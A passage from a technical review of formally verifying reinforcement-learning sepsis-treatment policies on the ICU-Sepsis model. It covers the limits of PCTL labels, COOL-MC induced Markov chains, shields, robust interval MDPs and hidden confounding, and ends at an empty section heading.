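A property can be correct PCTL and still fail to express what the clinicians meant. In ICU-Sepsis, one reason is that the model's dose levels don't match the clinicians' thresholds. Scenario A allows up to 20 ml of fluid an hour, or 80 ml per four-hour block, but the model's third fluid level runs from 50 to 180 ml. A label that includes only the two lowest levels misses patients who receive between 50 and 80 ml, while one that includes the third also counts patients who receive more than twice the limit. Scenario B starts at a vasopressor dose of 0.65, but the model's top level includes everything above 0.45, so a label for that level would count doses that the experts did not object to.

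Averaging causes more serious errors, because a label based on cluster averages misses patients whose MAP is below 55 but whose cluster average is higher. Only about 3 per cent of the data points in the Festor study had a MAP below 55, so few clusters, or none, may have an average that low. If none does, no cluster gets the label, and `P<=0 [ F "untreated_low_bp" ]` is true of every policy, even one that never treats anybody.

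Two quick tests would expose this. An auditor can compute the highest probability of reaching any state with a MAP below 55. If it is zero, no policy can violate the requirement. The auditor can also check a policy that never gives any treatment, which should fail. Raising the threshold to 65 would include more states, but it would also flag clusters in which nearly everyone is above 55. A better label would use the fraction of patients in each cluster who are below the threshold. Computing that fraction requires the original records because the public ICU-Sepsis files contain only averages.

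Even a well-chosen label depends on its threshold. Festor and colleagues acknowledged that low and high blood pressure have no clear cut-offs, and they repeated their comparison over a range of values. Designers can repeat a policy's safety check in the same way. If the policy passes at a threshold of 55 mmHg and fails at 57, they should not present the pass as a safety guarantee.

A limit on dose changes raises a different difficulty, because the model does not remember the last dose. One of the 47 features in ICU-Sepsis is the vasopressor dose, but the value for a state is the average of what doctors gave to the patients in that cluster. It doesn't change with what the policy chose a moment ago. The auditor has to add a variable, here called `last`, that holds the previous vasopressor level from 1 to 5. Every command then also sets its new value. For the dose from state 212 used earlier,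 which includes no vasopressor, the command becomes

```
[a10] s=212 -> 0.45:(s'=87)&(last'=1) + 0.30:(s'=340)&(last'=1)
               + 0.15:(s'=212)&(last'=1) + 0.075:(s'=714)&(last'=1)
               + 0.025:(s'=713)&(last'=1);
```

The number of states for living patients grows from 713 to at most 3,565, which is still small for a model checker. An auditor can label every state in which `last` is 1 and the policy gives level 5, or the reverse, and compute the probability that a patient ever experiences such a jump. To comply, the policy also needs `last` as an input.

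However, the extra variable only lets the checker count jumps. The transition probabilities don't depend on `last`, so in the model a sudden jump to the maximum dose does no more harm than staying on it. Estimating the harm would require separate counts for each previous dose. ICU-Sepsis already has fewer than 13 rows for each combination of state and dose, and splitting them by previous dose would leave between two and three. The four-hour blocks are also too coarse, because a doctor who raises the dose in small steps over four hours looks the same in the data as one who raises it all at once.

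A policy can also satisfy a single requirement without treating patients well. A policy that never gives a vasopressor never changes the dose abruptly, and one that gives every patient a small dose never leaves low blood pressure untreated. An auditor should therefore check the requirements together and include a minimum probability of survival among them.

### Which requirements have clinical support

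Whether a requirement is worth proving depends on the clinical evidence for it. The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, published by the Society of Critical Care Medicine, are a rough guide. They distinguish between recommending a treatment and only suggesting it, and rate how certain the evidence is.

| Possible requirement | Closest recommendation in 2026 | Strength and certainty |
|---|---|---|
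| Do not leave low pressure untreated | Give fluid first, then a vasopressor if pressure stays low | Suggested, very low |
| Do not give the maximum vasopressor dose at high pressure | Aim for a MAP of 65 initially, not higher | Recommended, moderate |
| Accept a lower pressure from age 65 | Aim for 60–65 | Suggested, low |
| Base fluid limits on CVP | Prefer dynamic measures to static ones alone | Suggested, low |
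| Keep lactate below a limit | Repeat lactate measurements to guide treatment | Suggested, low |
| Cap fluid after the first 30 ml per kilogram | Choose a liberal or restrictive strategy for each patient | Suggested, low |

The rule against high vasopressor doses at high pressure has the best support, because trials have compared higher and lower blood pressure targets. The poor rating for untreated low pressure applies to the order in which fluid and vasopressors are given, so it doesn't imply that the panel doubts the danger of a MAP below 55.

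The exact threshold is less certain. A requirement to treat every patient below 65 mm Hg would fail a policy that leaves a 75-year-old at 62, which is acceptable under the guideline. The guideline also describes a range of about 5 mm Hg either side of 65 as reasonable. Scenario A's threshold of 55 avoids both problems, but it allows a policy to leave a 40-year-old untreated at 57. Separate thresholds by age would follow the guideline more closely, although a patient's age in ICU-Sepsis is also a cluster average.

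The scenarios that rely on CVP are harder to defend. CVP is a static measure, and Festor and colleagues call it a poor proxy that they used because the data contained nothing better. The guideline's preferred measures show how the circulation responds when doctors raise the patient's legs or give a small amount of fluid. The new edition adds active removal of fluid in the later phase of sepsis, according to CHEST Physician. This supports the concern behind scenario D, but the particular combination of numbers that defines the scenario lacks support.

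The guideline supports measuring lactate repeatedly but sets no upper limit that treatment must enforce. It advises adjusting fluid to the patient after the first dose, rather than continuing until lactate is normal. A rule that pushes a policy to lower lactate regardless of other effects could therefore cause the fluid overload that scenario D is meant to prevent. MedGym uses a lactate limit of 4.0 for sepsis and 2.0 in a second setting for acute low blood pressure.

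There is even less basis for a general cap on fluid, because the trials of liberal and restrictive strategies varied widely in their protocols and volumes. The initial 30 ml per kilogram would make a clearer requirement, but the fluid levels in ICU-Sepsis are too coarse to represent it. Under the guideline, doctors adjust the vasopressor dose to keep MAP in range, but its vasopressor recommendations set no maximum change in dose. The limit in the Jia study comes from clinical knowledge of how fast the drug acts and from the model's dose levels.

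Even the best-supported rule has exceptions. Festor and colleagues mention that doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure far above normal in patients with bleeding around the brain, so that enough blood gets through narrowed arteries. A strict ban on scenario B would forbid this treatment. To allow it, the model would need a state variable for the diagnosis, which vital signs and laboratory values alone do not provide.

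## Verifying one trained policy

The bounds of 0.633 and 0.8751 on survival hold for every policy on ICU-Sepsis, but a hospital would use a single policy, whose result could lie anywhere between them. To find out where, COOL-MC removes every choice that the policy does not make. What remains is the *induced Markov chain*, which has states and probabilities but no decisions. If *π(s)* is the dose that the policy gives in state *s*, the chain moves from *s* to *s′* with probability

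p_π(s, s′) = p(s, π(s), s′)

On such a chain, Storm computes one probability for a property instead of a highest and a lowest.

### Building the chain

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, introduced the tool. Storm normally explores every action in every state. COOL-MC makes it call a function that runs the trained network and returns one action. For the sepsis policy, the procedure is:

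1. Start with an empty chain and go to the model's initial state.
2. If the chain already contains this state, or the state cannot affect the property, stop following this path.
3. Otherwise, add the state, look up its 47 readings and attach its labels.
4. Give the readings to the policy, which returns a dose.
5. Copy the probability of each next state under that dose from the model, and ignore all other doses.
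6. Repeat from step 2 for each of those next states.
7. When no unexplored states are left, pass the chain and the property to Storm.

If the policy picks a0 in state 0 of the earlier toy model, COOL-MC adds state 0 and copies the two transitions for a0 (to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to survival with probability 0.3) without exploring a1. State 1 has only one action, so COOL-MC copies its transitions to survival and death. Both end the stay, so the chain is complete. Its survival probability is 0.86, the model's maximum, whereas picking a1 would have given the minimum, 0.32.

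Both chains keep all four of the toy model's states but have four transitions each instead of six. A chain has fewer states than its model only if the policy never reaches some of them or step 2 lets the search stop early. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a study of bridge maintenance, gives an example of early stopping. The chain for "some bridge fails" had 27,856 states, while the chain for "some bridge is in poor condition" had only 5,174, because the search can stop as soon as a bridge is in poor condition.

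COOL-MC needs only the network's output, so it works with any kind of network. However, the policy must choose from a finite list of actions, so a network that outputs a dose in millilitres would need its output rounded to one of the five levels. The policy must also be memoryless, meaning that the dose depends only on the current state. The language model of Pei and colleagues also uses a patient's past doses, so COOL-MC could check it only if someone added those doses to the state, which would multiply the number of states.

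A result applies to one set of network weights. If the designers retrain the network, they have to build and check a new chain.

### Imitating the optimal policy

To train the sepsis policy, Gross first used the model checker Storm to compute the dose with the highest survival probability in each state. He then trained a neural network to reproduce these doses from the readings of each cluster centre. This method, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning with an expert's decisions as the correct answers. Here those decisions came from Storm rather than a doctor.

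Behavioural cloning often fails when a mistake takes the policy to a state that the examples don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. This is unlikely here because Storm's solution supplies an example for every state. The network is also large enough to memorise them. Its four layers of 512 neurons have roughly 800,000 weights for about 700 examples, and training used each example 65 times.

In the second stage, the network trained on 25,000 simulated stays with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes actions that led to good outcomes more probable. It also limits how much each update changes the policy, here by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent of its previous value. Gross wanted the policy to be able to find other doses that were just as good as those it had copied.

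### The shield

During the second stage, a shield checked every dose before the simulated patient received it. A shield keeps a policy's actions within an allowed set, and there are two common designs. One blocks forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines this design so that the remaining actions keep their relative probabilities. If a network gives three doses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield forbids the first, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4. Gross used the other design, post-shielding, which lets the policy choose any action and replaces it if it is forbidden.

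Designers must also decide which actions a shield should block. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that computes the probability that each action leads to a violation of a safety rule within the next few steps. It blocks an action if this probability is too far above that of the safest available action. Gross's shield was much stricter. It allowed only doses that achieve the highest possible survival probability in the model, and replaced any other dose with one of these at random.

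Such a shield leaves PPO very little to learn. Two doses count as equally good only if their survival probabilities are the same, and exact ties should be rare because the model estimates each dose from a separate group of patients. In most states, the shield probably allowed only the dose that the network had already copied. The second stage also could not raise survival, because the copied policy was already the best possible.

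Gross describes the shield only as part of training, and the procedure for building the chain uses the network's dose without correcting it. The verified results therefore apply to the network without the shield.

This makes the check more useful, because policies trained with a shield can behave badly without one. Könighofer and colleagues trained programs to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The shield improved performance during training, but in most experiments, policies trained with it were less safe once it was removed than policies trained without one. Because a blocked action never produces a bad result, the program may not learn to avoid it. Penalising the program for each blocked action did not solve the problem, and the researchers suggest keeping the shield on when the policy is used. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022)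 instead proposes applying the shield less and less often during training, so that the program can gradually learn from the results of its own choices.

Gross's network passed this test on the model's states. Neither the shield nor the proof extends beyond those states. A shield for real patients could assign each patient to the nearest cluster and allow only the best dose for that cluster, but it would then determine nearly every dose and make the network redundant.

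### The verified results

Gross labelled each state with the dose the policy chose there. In these labels, `fl` stands for fluid and `vp` for vasopressor, and the levels run from 0 (none) to 4 (the highest).

| Outcome for a patient | Property | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | `P=? [ F "survived" ]` | 0.8751 |
| Dies | `P=? [ F "died" ]` | 0.1249 |
| Survives with no treatment throughout | `P=? [ "fl0_vp0" U "survived" ]` | 0.2159 |
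| Receives maximum fluid without vasopressor at some point | `P=? [ F "fl4_vp0" ]` | 0.5414 |
| Receives the maximum of both at some point | `P=? [ F "fl4_vp4" ]` | 0.1029 |

The policy's survival probability equals the optimum to four decimal places. No policy can exceed the optimum from any state, so a good choice in one state cannot make up for a poor one in another. The policy must therefore be close to optimal in every state that many patients reach. The match confirms that the training worked, but it adds no evidence about whether the doses are good for patients, because the network was trained and evaluated on the same model.

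The treatment results are more informative than the survival figure, which does not show how the policy treats patients. About a quarter of survivors (0.2159 out of 0.8751) never receive fluid or a vasopressor during the modelled period. To judge whether withholding treatment is reasonable, an auditor also needs to know how many untreated patients die. Gross does not report this figure, although `P=? [ "fl0_vp0" U "died" ]` would give it. Based on the published numbers, the death rate among patients who are never treated could be from 0 to 37 per cent.

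The 0.5414 for maximum fluid is less aggressive than it sounds, because the top fluid level starts at only 530 millilitres in four hours and so includes the guideline's usual first dose. The same dose could harm a patient who has already accumulated ten litres, but it would have the same label.

Gross also found that the policy gives no treatment in 32.4 per cent of states, maximum fluid alone in 20.4 per cent, and the second-highest fluid level alone in 14.9 per cent. These shares are a poor measure of how many patients receive each treatment, because some states are much more common than others and a patient passes through several. For example, the policy gives the maximum of both treatments in only 2.8 per cent of states, but 10.29 per cent of patients receive that combination at least once.

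None of these figures is compared with medical practice. The estimated clinician policy in ICU-Sepsis also produces a Markov chain, so an auditor could compute the same probabilities for it and see where the trained policy differs from what doctors usually do.

### What "safe" meant

Gross calls the result a safe policy, but the shield's only criterion was survival in the model. It had no separate rules about blood pressure, fluid overload or sudden changes in dose, and the published results include no test of the four hazards that Festor and colleagues defined for the AI Clinician.

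A shield usually enforces a requirement that the reward leaves out. In one navigation task in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program is rewarded for completing the task, while the shield keeps it from slipping into lava. Without the shield, the program eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. In the sepsis study, the shield and the reward serve the same goal, so the shield cannot catch a policy that achieves high survival by dangerous means.

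The shield could even prevent a safer choice. Suppose that in some state, estimated survival is 0.801 with a high vasopressor dose and 0.800 with a low dose. The shield forbids the low dose, although a difference of 0.001 is too small to be meaningful when the estimates may rest on a few dozen patients. A shield based on clinical hazards would instead forbid specific combinations of patient condition and dose, and let the policy choose among the rest.

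Checking a hazard would have taken little extra work. Gross mentions, as an example of what COOL-MC can answer, the probability that a policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but gives no result for it. The states already carried labels for low blood pressure and for the chosen dose, so a related property could be

```
P=? [ F ("low_bp" & "fl0_vp0") ]
```

This is the probability that a patient ever has low blood pressure and receives neither treatment. It would share the weaknesses of labels based on cluster averages, but it would test something that training did not optimise.

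### Why train a network at all?

Storm had already found the best policy, as a table with one dose per state. Gross gives three reasons for training a network to reproduce it.

A network might generalise to patients outside the model, but Gross did not test this on patient records. A table can also handle new patients if someone assigns each one to the nearest cluster. A network can give different doses to two patients in the same cluster, which may be an advantage, but those differences depend on the curve the network happened to fit between about 700 points.

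Gross also argues that computing the best policy becomes impossible for larger models. Designers could then train a network on a smaller version of the model and verify it on the larger one. This is a good reason to develop the method, but it does not apply to ICU-Sepsis, where training relied on the exact solution of the same model that Gross then used to verify the network.

The last reason is that COOL-MC's explanation methods work on networks. They can show which readings this network uses, but another network could give the same doses in every state while relying on different readings. Explaining the network therefore does not necessarily explain the optimal policy.

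### Models too large to check whole

COOL-MC's main advantage is that it can check a policy when the full model does not fit in memory. The sepsis study doesn't test this, because Storm could check the full model on the same computer. The chain kept all 717 states, and only the number of transitions fell, from 112,821 to 35,045. The number of states could hardly have fallen under any policy, because the artificial initial state leads directly to every cluster in which a patient's record began. With about 17,000 patients and 713 clusters, nearly every cluster must have been the starting point of at least one record.

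The model file appears to list only about three doses per state, presumably the admissible ones, although Gross writes that all actions are available in every state. With all 25 doses in each state, the full model should have roughly 25 times as many transitions as the chain, which keeps one dose per state, but it has only 3.2 times as many. Leaving out the others would not change the survival bounds, because the doses that ICU-Sepsis fills in by averaging can never be the best or the worst.

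It could still affect the treatment results. In the bridge study, when the policy selects an unavailable action, the simulator uses the first available one instead. If the sepsis model works the same way, a label could name one dose while the chain follows another. Imitation training makes this unlikely, but the survival result doesn't rule it out. In a state with only one available dose, the simulator would use that dose whatever the network chose. *MC PIA*, the guide to one version of the COOL-MC code, advises modellers to make every action available in every state where possible.

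Other applications of the tool show larger reductions:

| Model | Full model: states | Full model: transitions | Chain: states | Chain: transitions | Storm could check the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 717 | 112,821 | 717 | 35,045 | Yes |
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | 5,209 | 41,987 | Yes |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 50,915,203 | 27,856 | 227,468 | Yes |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | No |

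The platelet study (Gross, 2026, *COOL-MC*) is about a blood bank that decides each day how many units of platelets to order. Platelets expire within about five days, so ordering too many wastes them and ordering too few endangers patients. Gross trained the policy with PPO for 25,000 episodes, as in the sepsis study, but describes no imitation stage or shield. The chain had over 99.6 per cent fewer states than the full model.

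Without a known solution to copy, the policy did much worse relative to the optimum. It had a 2.9 per cent chance of running out of platelets within 200 steps, or 100 days, compared with about 3 in ten billion for the best possible policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the best policy only has to avoid running out and can keep the store as full as the rules allow, while a real blood bank also has to limit waste. Verification still revealed things about the policy that its designers had not built in, including that in about half of the cases in which the blood bank ran out, stock had never fallen below five units first, so staff would have had no warning.

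Storm could solve the full platelet model, so the collision-avoidance task is the only row in the table that tests the claim about size. In this task, a program must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the task's full model. Gross and colleagues built the chain in about 52 minutes, and Storm then checked it in under 4 minutes. They also succeeded on an 11 × 11 grid, but the check failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

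The method therefore extended what the laptop could handle only slightly. The chain for the 10 × 10 grid kept nearly every state, because the program and both obstacles could each be on any of 100 squares, which gives a million combinations. *MC PIA* reports a chain of only 100,000 states for the same model under a policy trained for two episodes, as would be expected if the program used only ten of the squares. The memory saved depends on how much of the model the policy visits, which designers can't know until they have trained the policy.

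## What a verified probability is worth when the model is uncertain

The survival probability of 0.8751 that Gross verified for his trained policy is exact only if every transition probability in ICU-Sepsis is exact. For real patients, those probabilities could be wrong for three reasons. Some are estimated from only about 20 records. Doctors chose doses partly based on signs that nobody recorded, a problem known as hidden confounding. All the records come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, so they may not describe patients elsewhere or today.

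### Sampling error in the four-state example

In the earlier toy model, the verified survival probability under the best action was 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, where 0.7 is the probability of moving to state 1 and 0.8 is the probability of surviving from there.

Now suppose that the 0.8 is a count: 16 of 20 patients in state 1 survived. Even if the true probability were only 0.7, at least 16 of 20 would survive about 24 per cent of the time. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a proportion *p* among *n* patients, it runs between the two values of

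[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the interval is about 0.58 to 0.92. The verified 0.86 then becomes a range from 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.71 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.92 = 0.94.

If the 0.7 also came from 20 patients, it has its own interval of about 0.48 to 0.85. Overall survival is lowest when transfers to state 1 are most frequent and survival there is lowest, and highest at the opposite extremes, so the range widens to 0.64–0.96. An auditor who requires 80 per cent survival can't tell from these data whether the policy meets the requirement, although a checker given only the 0.86 would report that it does.

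### Checking many models at once

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. It stands for every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within those limits and add up to 1 for each state and action. Robust model checking computes what a policy achieves in the worst of these models. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, give the recursion for the probability of reaching a target such as survival:

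V(s) = max over *a* of [ min over *μ* of Σ μ(s′) × V(s′) ],

with V(s) = 1 in the target states. Here *μ* is any set of next-state probabilities that the intervals allow for state *s* and action *a*. The policy picks the action, and an imagined opponent then picks the probabilities that hurt it most. For a policy that is already trained, the maximum drops out and only the opponent's choice remains.

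The opponent's choice is easy to compute. Suppose a dose can lead to three next states:

| Next state | Value | Estimate | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50–0.80 | 0.50 |
| Worse | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15–0.45 | 0.40 |
| Death | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.10 |

The checker first assigns every next state its lower limit, which accounts for 0.67 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.33, starting with the state of lowest value. Death receives 0.08, which brings it to its upper limit, and the worse state receives the other 0.25. The dose has a value of 0.69 in this worst case, compared with 0.765 under the estimated probabilities.

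Storm can already compute the range of probabilities for a fixed policy when the model is uncertain. Volk and colleagues describe a robust mode, which resolves the uncertainty against the policy and gives the bottom of the range, and a cooperative mode, which resolves it in the policy's favour and gives the top.

Robust checking can also change which dose looks best. If 16 of 20 patients survived after one dose and 312 of 400 after another, ordinary checking ranks the first higher, with a survival probability of 0.80 against 0.78. In the worst case, the first probability falls to 0.58 and the second only to 0.74, so a robust policy would choose the second dose. A dose that no doctor gave in some state gets the interval from 0 to 1 for every outcome, as Schnitzer and colleagues recommend, so in the worst case every patient who receives it there dies. This is a much safer default for an audit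 than the averaging rule in ICU-Sepsis, which makes an untried dose look about as good as the usual ones.

### Small errors over a whole stay

Volk and colleagues tried interval checking on their board game by widening the probability of each die face from 1/6 (0.167) to the interval from 5/36 to 7/36, which is less than 3 percentage points either way. The players' best chance of winning was 0.6314 with a fair die, but with the interval it ranged from 0.4315 in the worst case to 0.7961 in the best. A game lasts about 21 or 22 rounds, so a small bias in the die can affect many rolls.

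A stay in ICU-Sepsis lasts about ten steps. If each step carries a 1.3 per cent risk of death, 88 per cent of patients survive all ten. Survival falls to 79 per cent if the true risk is 2.3 per cent and rises to 97 per cent if it is 0.3 per cent. An error of one percentage point per step therefore shifts survival by about nine points. To estimate a risk of 1.3 per cent to within one point, a modeller needs around 500 records for that state and dose, far more than the 20 or so that ICU-Sepsis requires.

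These figures assume the worst case, in which all ten errors point in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel. If ten independent estimates each have a 95 per cent margin of one point, the margin on survival is about three points, not nine. The robust range is therefore usually too pessimistic for a policy fixed before looking at the data.

The cancellation argument is weaker for an optimised policy, because maximising survival favours doses that by chance look better in the records than they are. The errors along such a policy's path therefore tend to inflate the estimated survival, so Gross's 0.8751 is probably too high even if the records had no other fault.

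### What learned intervals guarantee

Where do the limits come from? Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, learn them from counts, in two ways. The simpler way puts a margin around each observed proportion, based on Hoeffding's inequality. With *n* records and an allowed error rate *γ*, the margin is

√(ln(2/γ) / 2n).

The designer divides the total error rate among all the transitions so that, with, say, 95 per cent probability, every interval contains the true transition probability. The true MDP then lies inside the learned model with that same probability, and when it does, any policy's worst-case value on the learned model is a lower bound on that policy's true value.

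This guarantee would require a lot of data for ICU-Sepsis. Gross's version has 112,821 transitions, so each interval is allowed an error rate of only about one in 2.3 million. For a margin of 5 percentage points, Hoeffding's formula then requires about 3,060 records per combination of state and dose. The whole dataset has 226,000 rows, enough for 74 such combinations. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is usually narrower, but at this error rate it still runs from 0.24 to 0.997 for 16 survivors among 20. The toy policy's survival probability would then lie between 0.47 and 0.998, a range that is sound but so wide that it is almost useless.

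One remedy is to use what different transitions have in common, whereas interval models let the opponent set each transition separately. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives varies by location but always depends on the same two unknown reliabilities, so data from one location narrow the estimates for all the others. In their benchmarks, using this shared structure gave substantially tighter estimates than separate intervals. It also makes the computation harder, so they keep it manageable by slightly enlarging the set of allowed models.

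Sharing data in this way would help sepsis models more than most. If 50 states shared one response to a dose, their 50 sets of 20 records would pool into one set of 1,000, and the Wilson margin around 0.8 would shrink from 17 points to about 2.5. But the modeller must know the formula that connects the transitions. Engineers can write one down for a satellite link, but there is no agreed formula for how a vasopressor changes the course of 713 clusters of patients, and a wrong one would invalidate the guarantee. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) takes a middle course on a related hospital problem by treating the transition probabilities as mixtures of a limited number of uncertain factors, which allows for correlations between them.

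Suilen and colleagues also assume that the model's graph, the set of possible transitions, is known. For patients, this assumption matters most where the records show no deaths. If all 20 patients who received some dose survived the next step, a table of proportions contains no transition to death, so death remains impossible in the model even after an interval is placed around each recorded transition. Yet the Wilson interval for 0 deaths in 20 reaches 16 per cent. A careful modeller would add a transition to death from every state in which the patient is alive, with an interval that starts at 0. Robust value iteration can handle such intervals for survival questions.

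The procedure that Suilen and colleagues describe also assumes that more data can be collected. When the guarantee is too weak, the program collects more, favoring parts of the model about which little is known. Someone studying old hospital records can't order 3,000 more trials of a rare dose.

### Has anyone done this for ICU-Sepsis?

No interval version of ICU-Sepsis appears to have been published. Choudhary and colleagues addressed sampling error by removing rare doses, and Gross's probabilities all come from point estimates.

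The closest work, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), uses a much simpler sepsis model. Its simulated patients have four vital signs, each low, normal or high, and three treatments that are either on or off. An interval MDP was learned from 100,000 simulated paths, with 90 per cent overall confidence in the intervals. The worst-case results were slightly lower than the results under the simulator's true probabilities. ICU-Sepsis has a more detailed state and data from only about 17,000 patients, so its intervals would lower the worst-case results much more.

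A first attempt would still be feasible. The public files give proportions without counts, but the proportions limit what the counts can be. In the invented state 212, the probabilities 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025 are all multiples of 1/40, so the number of records must be a multiple of 40. Someone with access to MIMIC-III could recount the records. COOL-MC would then build an interval Markov chain from the same trained network, and the 0.8751 would become a range. Even individual 95 per cent intervals, without the strict joint guarantee, would show which states contribute most to the uncertainty.

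### When sicker patients get more of the drug

More records would not remove hidden confounding. Suppose 200 patients are in the same state of a model. Half look well at the bedside, and half look ill in ways that nobody enters in the chart, such as mottled skin. The drug raises survival from 90 to 95 per cent among those who look well and from 50 to 60 per cent among those who look ill. Doctors give it to 20 of the patients who look well and 80 of those who look ill.

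| | Given the drug | Survivors | Not given the drug | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look well | 20 | 19 | 80 | 72 |
| Look ill | 80 | 48 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 67 | 100 | 82 |

In the model, the survival probability is 0.67 with the drug and 0.82 without it. A policy based on these probabilities withholds the drug from everyone, and survival falls to 70 per cent. If it had given everyone the drug, 77.5 per cent would have survived.

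Intervals for sampling error don't help here. The Wilson interval for 67 out of 100 treated patients is 0.57 to 0.75, which excludes the true value of 0.775. With 100,000 treated patients, it would narrow to within 0.003 of 0.67. Suilen and colleagues' guarantee applies to the process that produced the data, in which doctors chose who got the drug. It doesn't cover a policy that ignores the bedside signs, because such a policy creates a different process.

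The records limit the possible survival rates even without any assumption about the doctors. If all 200 patients had received the drug, 67 of the 100 who did receive it would still have survived. The other 100 might all have died or all have lived, so the survival rate would be between 67/200 and 167/200, or 0.335 and 0.835. The same reasoning gives 0.41 to 0.91 for withholding the drug. Each range contains the true survival rate, but the ranges overlap too much to show which choice is better.

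Over a long treatment, such limits become almost uninformative. The width of the range equals the share of patients whose treatment differed from the policy. If treatment differs from the policy for half of the remaining patients at each of ten steps, the range for survival covers 99.9 per cent of possible values.

### Putting a limit on what doctors knew

Researchers narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much hidden signs influenced the doctors. Suppose clinicians are confident that any patient in this state, however well or ill they looked, had between a one-in-three and a two-in-three chance of getting the drug. Each treated patient then represents between 1.5 and 3 of the 200 patients. The 33 treated patients who died represent between 49.5 and 99 deaths, so survival under the drug is between 101/200 (0.505) and 150.5/200 (0.753).

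The true value of 0.775 lies outside this range too, because the assumption was wrong. In the example, patients who looked well had a 20 per cent chance of treatment, and those who looked ill had an 80 per cent chance. With those limits, the range becomes 0.42 to 0.79, which includes the true value. The records would look the same under either assumption, so only knowledge of how the doctors decided whom to treat can justify the choice between them.

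*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) develops limits of this type for sequences of decisions. It finds that when a hidden factor can affect every decision, even a little confounding at each one can badly bias the estimate, because the errors multiply. In the example above, a treated patient given a weight of 2 might need a weight of 3, which is 1.5 times as much. Over ten decisions, that factor grows to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

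They obtain useful limits by assuming that the hidden factor directly affects only one decision and influences later ones only through its consequences. In their tests on simulated sepsis treatment, some conclusions from ordinary evaluation held up and others did not. The assumption might suit a single early choice, such as whether to start a treatment on arrival. It is harder to defend for vasopressors, because a doctor at the bedside sees the patient's skin and alertness again before each dose change.

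Wider intervals in a model checker can in principle cover hidden confounding, because the robust recursion works with any interval, wherever its limits come from. But an auditor has to set those limits by clinical judgement, since the counts don't record what the doctors saw. The limits also have to allow for a hidden condition that lasts. A patient who looks ill now will probably still look ill four hours later, so an interval for the average patient isn't enough. In the example, the survival interval with the drug has to reach from 0.60, for patients who look ill, to 0.95, for those who look well. Over ten steps, intervals that wide would leave few policies with a useful guarantee. Lally and colleagues leave unobserved confounding in recorded data to future work, and their simulated data contain none, because the program that chose the treatments used no information beyond the model's own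 states.

### Another hospital or another decade

When Gross verified his policy in 2026, the records it was based on were about 14 to 25 years old, so clinical practice may have changed since they were collected.

A verified survival probability is easy to update if a hospital admits sicker patients but each type of patient responds to treatment as before, because only the model's initial probabilities change. The checker has already computed a survival probability for every state, so an auditor can average them with new weights. For instance, if 95 per cent of mild cases and 60 per cent of severe ones survive under the same policy, overall survival is 86 per cent when a quarter of patients are severe cases and 77.5 per cent when half are.

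The problem is much harder if the same state and dose now lead to different next states. Antibiotics, ventilation and nursing all affect what happens in the next four hours, but none of them is among the 25 actions in ICU-Sepsis. The model's transition probabilities include only their average effect. If a hospital starts antibiotics earlier than the Boston hospital did, its patients may do better after every dose, and the best dose may also differ.

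An interval based on the old counts does not account for such a change. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution, and MIMIC-III may violate that assumption even within the years it covers. If survival after some dose rose steadily from 0.70 in 2001 to 0.80 in 2012, the pooled records would give an estimate of about 0.75, with a narrow interval that would be too low for 2012.

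Suilen and colleagues' other way of learning intervals can adapt to change. Each interval has a strength, which is the number of records it counts for, and the strength is itself a range. Suppose the old interval for survival is 0.70 to 0.80, with a strength between 20 and 100 records, and a new hospital contributes 50 patients:

- If 38 of them survive (76 per cent), the new data agree with the old interval. It narrows to 0.72–0.79.
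- If 20 survive (40 per cent), the new data conflict with it. It moves down and widens to 0.49–0.67.

For the lower limit in the second case, the old value counts as only 20 records: (20 × 0.70 + 20) / 70 = 0.49. For the upper limit, it counts as 100: (100 × 0.80 + 20) / 150 = 0.67. The wider interval is a useful warning that the model has changed, but it still excludes the new hospital's 40 per cent and won't describe that hospital well without more local data. It also lacks the formal guarantee of the Hoeffding intervals.

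An interval cannot correct for a state that means something different in the new setting. A patient who has just reached an emergency department may have no blood gas results yet, so the program has to fill in several of the 47 features before it can assign a cluster. Other patients may not resemble any of the 713 clusters. The program still assigns them to the nearest one, and the resulting probability is precise but describes different patients. An auditor should check how far new patients lie from the cluster centres before looking at any verified result.

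### Tests that can prove a simulator wrong

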